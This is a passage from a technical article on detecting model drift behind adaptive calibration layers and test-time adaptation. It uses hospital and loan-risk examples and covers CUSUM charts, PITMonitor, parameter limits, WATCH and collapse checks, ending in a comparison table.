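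A hospital can keep the launch versions of its model and calibration layer as a reference while using a regularly refitted layer for patient care. When outcomes arrive, the hospital compares them with what the launch version would have predicted. If only the layer has changed, the hospital needs only the stored raw scores to compute those predictions.

*The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) shows how much longer a shift stays visible in a frozen model's error than in an adapting model's. The researchers artificially shifted the outcomes that forecasting models receive and adapt to. In one setting, the shift raised the adapting model's error score to between 1.6 and 5.5 times its earlier average for 96 steps. Over the next 96 steps, the score was 0.20 to 1.18 times that average, so a monitor that checked every 96 steps would record at most one raised score. The frozen model's error stayed at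 14 to 17 times its earlier average for 2,000 steps.

For yes-or-no outcomes, a hospital can chart the frozen copy with the CUSUM that Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, designed for calibration. The chart compares two explanations of each outcome. Either the prediction p is right, or the true odds differ from the predicted odds by a chosen factor δ, which makes the risk

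g = δp/(δp + 1 − p).

Each case adds the logarithm of how much better g explains the outcome than p does:

W_t = log(g/p) if the event happens, and log((1 − g)/(1 − p)) if it does not

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + W_t).

With δ = 2, a patient with a predicted risk of 10% has an alternative risk g of 18.2%, so an event adds 0.60 to the total and a non-event subtracts 0.10. If the predictions are right, the total tends to fall by about 0.03 per patient, though the formula doesn't let it go below zero. If the odds have doubled, the total tends to rise by about 0.03 per patient until it crosses the alarm limit. A similar formula with a second parameter detects predictions that are too extreme or too moderate.

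The limit changes from case to case because an event is more surprising at a predicted risk of 1% than at 50%. At each step, the program simulates thousands of outcomes from the predictions and sets the limit so that a fixed share of the simulated charts would raise a false alarm. In the researchers' simulations, this share was 0.5%, which should give one false alarm every 200 steps on average. The actual averages ranged from 205 to 234 steps. When the odds of an event had doubled, the chart took 37 cases on average to signal.

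Franck and colleagues also tested the chart on the classifier that separates vehicles from animals. They left all birds and aeroplanes out of the training and calibration data. After the first 3,500 images in the stream, birds and aeroplanes made up half of the images. The chart had not signalled before that point, and it signalled at image 3,533.

The researchers in this experiment ran four one-sided versions of the chart, each designed to detect a different kind of miscalibration, and two of them missed the change. A hospital that doesn't know how its model will fail therefore needs several charts. The researchers also charted the raw scores, and that chart climbed from the beginning because the scores had never been calibrated. The frozen copy should therefore include the calibration layer used at launch.

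After an alarm, the hospital could recalibrate and resume monitoring, but Franck and colleagues advise against doing only that, because the reason for the change is likely to matter. Charting the frozen copy makes it harder to forget to look for that reason. In the earlier referral example, that chart would stay in alarm after the refit until somebody explained the change and approved a new reference.

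This persistence is also a drawback, because the frozen copy can raise an alarm even when patients are receiving correct probabilities. To check those probabilities, the hospital needs a separate chart of the corrected outputs. If the frozen copy is in alarm but the corrected outputs look fine, the layer is compensating for something. The AUC can help show whether the layer is correcting a harmless shift or hiding a weaker model.

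*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) uses both an adaptive and a fixed threshold for prediction sets. A language model answered questions with ten options, and the sets were meant to miss the right answer 10% of the time. After a harmful shift to computer science questions, the adaptive threshold missed 10.2%, but its sets contained 8.5 of the ten options on average. The fixed threshold missed 23.6%, and its alarm fired. After a harmless shift to business questions, the fixed threshold missed 6.7% and its alarm did not fire. Both thresholds use the same scores, so an operator can serve users with the adaptive one and monitor the fixed one.

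### PITMonitor and the cost of resetting

A CUSUM with a constant false-alarm rate will eventually raise a false alarm, however good the model is. PITMonitor, the method introduced in *When Your Model Stops Working*, instead limits the probability that a false alarm ever happens. It works as follows:

1. Find the percentile at which each outcome falls in the model's predicted distribution. If the model gave a 30% chance of a hospital stay shorter than the actual one, the value is 0.30. (For a yes-or-no outcome, this step needs a random draw, because only two results are possible.)
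2. Rank this value among all the values so far and convert the rank into a number between 0 and 1. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely.
3. Bet on where the next number will fall, using a histogram of earlier ones. The payoff, e_t, is above 1 if the number lands where the histogram is high and below 1 if it lands where the histogram is low.
4. Update the total winnings, M_t = e_t × (M_(t−1) + 1/(t(t + 1))), and raise an alarm when they reach 1/α.

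The small amount added at each step is a new stake, in case the change begins then. The stakes add up to 1. While the model is stable, the bets are fair, and someone who stakes a total of 1 on fair bets has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20. So with α = 5%, the monitor raises its alarm at 20, and staff can check it as often as they like.

The paper tests the monitor on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it. The monitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the streams and detected the change in all the others. On average it took 77 cases to detect a sudden change, 189 to detect a gradual one and 1,919 to detect one that began in part of the input range and spread. Adwin, the detector in Davis's maintenance program, was faster in all three settings, taking 27, 27 and 115 cases, and raised fewer false alarms. But its false-alarm guarantee applies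 to a single window of data, so the risk of a false alarm can accumulate over years of monitoring.

PITMonitor tests whether calibration has changed, so a model that has always been wrong in the same way does not set it off, but an improvement can. Behind a calibration layer that is regularly refitted, this can make a successful refit look like drift, because each refit is meant to change the relation between the corrected outputs and the outcomes. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) reports an alarm of this kind from a different monitor, which tracked the calibration slope of a loan-risk model. The alarm was for a rise in the slope, and it coincided with the model's first January refit after monitoring began.

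The hospital could restart the monitor after every refit, but this discards the evidence already collected. Suppose a slow drift triples the monitor's winnings every month. Without restarts, they would grow from 1 to 3, 9 and 27, and the alarm would sound in the third month. With monthly restarts, they would never get past 3. The monitor would also set its baseline from data that had already drifted. And every restart carries a new 5% risk of a false alarm, which could add up to 46% over twelve independent restarts.

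Because PITMonitor never restarts, new cases keep joining the ranking. After a change, the new pattern gradually becomes part of the monitor's baseline, and the signal fades. The longer the stable period before the change, the more slowly the bets adjust. PITMonitor therefore also has a limited time to detect a change, and it may miss one that comes late or reverses quickly. The paper suggests using fewer histogram bins or resetting the histogram from time to time.

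*A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) describes a similar choice for a simpler test, which keeps running totals of observed and expected events in ten risk groups. If the totals accumulate from launch, the test measures calibration over the whole period, so several good years can dilute a recent fault. The paper recommends starting new totals each month or quarter to follow drift, which works if each period has enough patients. In simulations, 2,000 patients were enough to detect a slope of 0.8 in 99% of runs, but a small hospital might need years to see that many.

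A monitor attached to the frozen copy doesn't have to restart after each refit, because the copy never changes. The hospital can then use statistical grounds, rather than the refitting schedule, to decide how much history to keep.

### Limits on the layer's parameters

Just as a factory can chart its controller's adjustments, a hospital can chart the layer's intercept and slope. It should measure both from launch. If each refit starts from the previous corrected outputs, the corrections combine. A layer with slope a₁ and intercept b₁, followed by one with slope a₂ and intercept b₂, has in total

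slope = a₁a₂

intercept = a₂b₁ + b₂.

In the earlier example of a model that weakened in twelve equal steps, every monthly refit had a slope of about 0.90, and its difference from 1 was hard to distinguish from chance. After four refits the total slope would be about 0.65. With 1,000 patients per batch, a total slope fitted to the raw scores has a standard error of about 0.07, so a limit of 0.7 is more than four standard errors below 1. The chart would usually cross that limit by the fourth refit. Davis's dynamic calibration curve could supply the same two numbers continuously if the hospital ran it on the raw scores.

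In *Which Loans, Not How Many*, the team recalibrates the intercept when the overall level of risk leaves its tolerance. If the slope falls below its boundary, the model instead goes to a review of how its scores relate to outcomes. The paper's restarted test of the level raised an alarm for all six versions of a loan-risk model. A test of whether the slope had fallen below 0.646 raised one for a single version, in May 2007. Under these rules, most alarms would have led to a simple correction of the intercept.

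US rules for smokestack monitors already restrict how instruments correct themselves. The Environmental Protection Agency requires monitors that adjust their own readings to record either the unadjusted reading or the amount of adjustment (EPA, 2016). Another federal rule covers instruments that measure how much light smoke blocks (eCFR). Dirt on the lens also blocks light, and the instrument can subtract this effect automatically, but the operator must clean the lens once the total correction exceeds 4% opacity.

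A hospital could adopt a similar rule. For example, the program might install a refit automatically only if the total slope stays above 0.7 and the total intercept stays within 0.69 of its launch value, which allows the odds to double or halve. It would hold any other refit for review. The referral example, with its intercept of 0.81, would trigger a review even though the correction was right, and the staff could approve it once they had found the cause.

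Refusing a refit leaves patients with uncorrected probabilities during the review. The hospital therefore has to decide beforehand whether to use a temporary correction in that period or withdraw the model. The correction seems reasonable when only the intercept has crossed its limit. If the slope has collapsed, the model may be of little use even after correction.

When a correction has many more parameters, a single measure of their total movement can be useful. Stan and Napoletano (2026), in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, studied panels of three language models that discuss a question before a program combines their answers. For each model, the program keeps a table of which answers that model tends to support when a given answer is true. The program fits these tables to labelled questions and uses them to weigh the models' answers, much as a calibration layer corrects a score.

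The researchers then replaced part of the labelled data with questions on which two of the three models had become unreliable, and refitted the tables. They measured how far the probabilities in each row had moved, on a scale from 0 to 1. The noise floor was 0.033, the average difference between two samples of unchanged data.

| Share of changed data | Drift in the fitted tables |
|---|---|
| None (noise floor) | 0.033 |
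| 10% | 0.036 |
| 20% | 0.074 |
| 30% | 0.105 |
| 100% | 0.358 |

When a fifth of the data changed, the tables moved by more than twice the noise floor. At that point the refitted panel was still right on only 26% of new questions, so the drift measure gave a warning well before refitting solved the problem. A change in a tenth of the data was indistinguishable from noise. Refitting more often on recent data would help, because a new fault would make up a large share of the window sooner.

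The same experiments include an extreme case of masking. With two unreliable models on the panel, a simple majority vote was right on 37% of yes-or-no questions, down from 73%. Stan and Napoletano recalibrated the vote's confidence with isotonic regression, and its calibration error fell from 0.461 to practically zero. Recalibration left the vote's accuracy unchanged, but its confidence now matched that accuracy.

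Charts of a layer's parameters can only show faults for which the layer has a parameter. An intercept-only layer has no slope, so its chart cannot show a falling one. Isotonic regression has neither an intercept nor a slope, so the hospital would have to fit a logistic layer alongside it for monitoring. Errors that cancel between groups of patients may leave both the intercept and the slope almost unchanged.

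### WATCH: absorbing mild shifts and betting on the rest

A layer that learns from all new outcomes will also learn from those that reveal a fault. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by adapting only to changes in the inputs. The paper gives the example of a model that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from a patient's age. An increase in young adult patients would be harmless, because the training data covers them well and their risk is easy to predict. But a patient population much older than the one in the training data, or a new microbe that is especially dangerous to children, should raise an alarm.

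WATCH measures each prediction's error, for example as the absolute difference between prediction and outcome. It then calculates a conformal p-value, the share of comparison cases whose error is at least as large as the new one, breaking ties at random. If nothing has changed, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The system bets against that even spread. Each bet multiplies its winnings by

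1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1 it bets on small p-values, so a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the winnings by 1.4 and one of 0.9 multiplies them by 0.6. The running total is a martingale, which means that its expected value stays the same while the bets are fair. An alarm at 100 times the initial stake therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever being false.

On its own, this test would also raise an alarm for harmless shifts. Suppose half of the comparison patients are old and half are young, and errors are always larger for the old. If only young patients then arrive, their errors will fall in the smaller half, so every p-value will be above 0.5. A system that kept betting on large p-values would multiply its stake by 100 after about 21 patients, even though the predictions had become more accurate.

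WATCH prevents this with a second martingale and a set of weights:

1. The second martingale bets only on the inputs, using how far each new case lies from its nearest neighbours. It needs no outcomes.
2. When its winnings pass a threshold, WATCH starts to train a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. From this it estimates how much more common each kind of input has become.
3. The main martingale then uses weighted p-values, in which comparison cases count more if they resemble the new inputs. In the example, the young patients get nearly all the weight, so the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 again.
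4. The main martingale keeps betting. If the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, or the new inputs are unlike anything in the comparison data, the weights cannot restore the even spread, and the winnings grow until the alarm sounds.

WATCH keeps its set of comparison cases fixed once the weighting begins. New inputs can change the weights, but new outcomes cannot change which errors count as normal. New outcomes can change this when a calibration layer is refitted, so the layer can absorb a concept shift that WATCH would detect.

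Staff can also use the two martingales to find the cause of an alarm. WATCH attributes the alarm to a severe change in the inputs if both have grown, and to a concept shift if only the main one has.

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on a survey of medical spending, with a harmless change in the inputs after 500 cases. Prediction intervals meant to contain 90% of outcomes still did. An ordinary conformal martingale raised unnecessary alarms, while WATCH raised none and produced narrower intervals. They then tested photographs with altered brightness. The ordinary martingale quickly raised an alarm for a very mild alteration that left more than half of the images clean, but WATCH did so only for the most severe one, which affected 70% of the images.

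They also measured how quickly each method detected a harmful concept shift. The last column of the table shows results for a method that directly tracks how often the prediction intervals miss the outcome. All three methods had a false-alarm probability of at most 1%.

| Average number of cases until the alarm | WATCH | Ordinary martingale | Tracking of missed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 115.8 | 114.8 | 536.6 |
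| Bicycle rentals | 190.0 | 192.4 | 602.5 |
| Superconducting materials | 173.2 | 169.7 | 802.9 |

WATCH was as fast as the ordinary martingale, so its ability to adapt barely slowed it in these tests. It was also three to five times as fast as tracking missed outcomes, because it uses the size of every error, not just whether the outcome fell outside the interval.

However, the false-alarm guarantee assumes that the estimated weights are right, so a poor estimate alone can set off an alarm. The researchers have also corrected an error in the underlying theory. The general theorem now requires that new data not depend on the order of past observations, but this correction does not affect the use of WATCH described here.

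WATCH can also give the wrong diagnosis. If the patients and the disease change together, both martingales grow, and WATCH would attribute the change to the inputs alone. A hospital might then collect more data on the new kind of patient and overlook that the risk has also changed for its usual patients.

*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) combines adaptation and detection differently, with an algorithm that works in increasingly long rounds and keeps the threshold for its prediction sets fixed within each round. After every outcome, the algorithm tests whether the threshold still suits the data. The test therefore has a constant reference within each round, unlike a monitor behind a layer that changes after every case.

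### Adaptation without outcomes

Unlike a calibration layer, which adjusts only a model's outputs, test-time adaptation changes some of the model's own parameters as new data arrive, even when no outcomes are available. TENT, a well-known method, adjusts an image classifier to make its predictions less uncertain. This often helps with moderately blurred or noisy images, but a classifier can also become less uncertain by confidently giving the same answer for every image.

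Researchers call this failure collapse, and it is hard to notice because the model stays confident and there are no labels to check its predictions against. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) explains that when a model predicts only a few classes, it is hard to tell whether it has collapsed or the incoming images really belong to those classes. The paper's method resets the model when its predictions become much more one-sided than usual. The paper finds that the model still adapts well after an unnecessary reset, so false alarms matter less.

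*The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) reduces the ambiguity with a stored bank of one entry per class. The program periodically classifies the bank with the current model and calculates the largest share of entries assigned to any one class. With 1,000 classes, this share should be about 0.1%, and it approaches 100% as the model collapses. Like the known positives used to test a detector, the bank does not depend on the current inputs. Neither check would detect a model whose errors were spread over many classes.

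Schirmer and colleagues monitor the error rate itself. Their monitor raises an alarm when

lower bound on the adapted model's average error since launch > upper bound on the original model's error at launch + tolerance.

The tolerance was usually 5 percentage points. The upper bound comes from labelled launch data. The lower bound comes from the count of cases above an uncertainty threshold, as described earlier. By simple counting,

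error rate = share uncertain − share uncertain but right + share confident but wrong.

Only the share of uncertain cases can be measured without labels. The method uses the launch value for the share that is uncertain but right, and leaves out the share that is confident but wrong. The result is a valid lower bound if, on average over time, the uncertain-but-right share rises above its launch value by no more than the confident-but-wrong share.

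For example, suppose the model was wrong on 15% of cases at launch, and 4% of cases were uncertain but right. If 30% of cases have been uncertain since launch, the error rate must be at least 26%. That is above the 20% limit, so the alarm sounds once there are enough cases to rule out chance.

Adaptation can change the scale of the model's uncertainty, so a fixed threshold would soon become unreliable. After each update, the program runs the adapted model on the same 1,000 labelled launch cases to reset the threshold. This is similar to refitting an alarm threshold, but it uses known labels from a fixed set and does not force the share of uncertain new cases back to a target.

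In tests, this monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps when the researchers added severe noise to photographs. It raised no alarm on unchanged photographs, or on satellite images where the error rate rose but stayed within the tolerance. The researchers also deliberately caused a collapse by making TENT learn too fast. The model soon assigned every image to one class, and the alarm sounded shortly afterwards. When the researchers treated average uncertainty as the error rate, the monitor missed nearly all the violations in their first experiment.

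The monitor failed with methods that adapt only a network's last layer. Their rescaling of that layer initially makes the model's uncertainty similar for all images, so uncertainty no longer separates mistakes from correct answers. Measuring how far each image lies from the typical example of its nearest class worked better. But an operator lacks the labels needed to find out that the usual measure was unsuitable.

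Late failures take longer to detect, because the monitor averages the error since launch. Suppose the limit is 20% and the model's error rate suddenly jumps from 15% to 60%. If this happens after 100 steps, the average passes the limit 13 steps later. If it happens after 900 steps, the average takes 113 steps to pass the limit. Any allowance for chance would make these delays longer.

The monitor compares the adapted model's current error with the original model's error at launch, so it also does not measure whether the original model has decayed. If adaptation compensates fully, the monitor raises no alarm while the original model gets steadily worse. In one experiment with gradually increasing noise, TENT delayed when the error rate crossed the limit. Users were better off during that delay, but the system was relying more and more on adaptation.

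An operator could check the original model by running the same monitor on a frozen copy, but the method is less dependable there. On severely noisy photographs, the assumption behind the lower bound failed throughout for the unadapted model, because the program updates the uncertainty threshold only when the model changes. A small sample of labelled cases would be safer for a frozen copy.

### Comparing the designs

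The delays in the table come from different tests, so they show what each design can do but can't be used to rank the designs. For designs that need outcomes, the wait for those outcomes adds to the delay shown.

| Design | Outcomes needed after launch | Delay before an alarm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration CUSUM on a frozen copy | Yes | 37 cases on average after the odds double | Miscalibration of a kind that nobody charted; a lower AUC while the copy stays calibrated |
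| PITMonitor on a frozen copy | Yes | 77 cases for a sudden change, 189 for a gradual one, 1,919 for one that spreads | Brief changes; changes after a long stable period; whether calibration got better or worse |
| Limits on the layer's parameters | Yes, for each refit | Until a refit crosses the limit | Faults for which the layer has no parameter; errors that cancel between groups; changes in a small share of the data |
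| WATCH | Yes | 116 to 190 cases after a concept shift | A concept shift behind an alarm that it blames on the inputs |
| Collapse checks | No | Until the next check | Errors spread over many classes |
| Risk monitor for test-time adaptation | No, only labelled launch data | Under 25 steps after a severe shift, longer late in deployment | Confident mistakes, including most concept shifts; decay of the original model |
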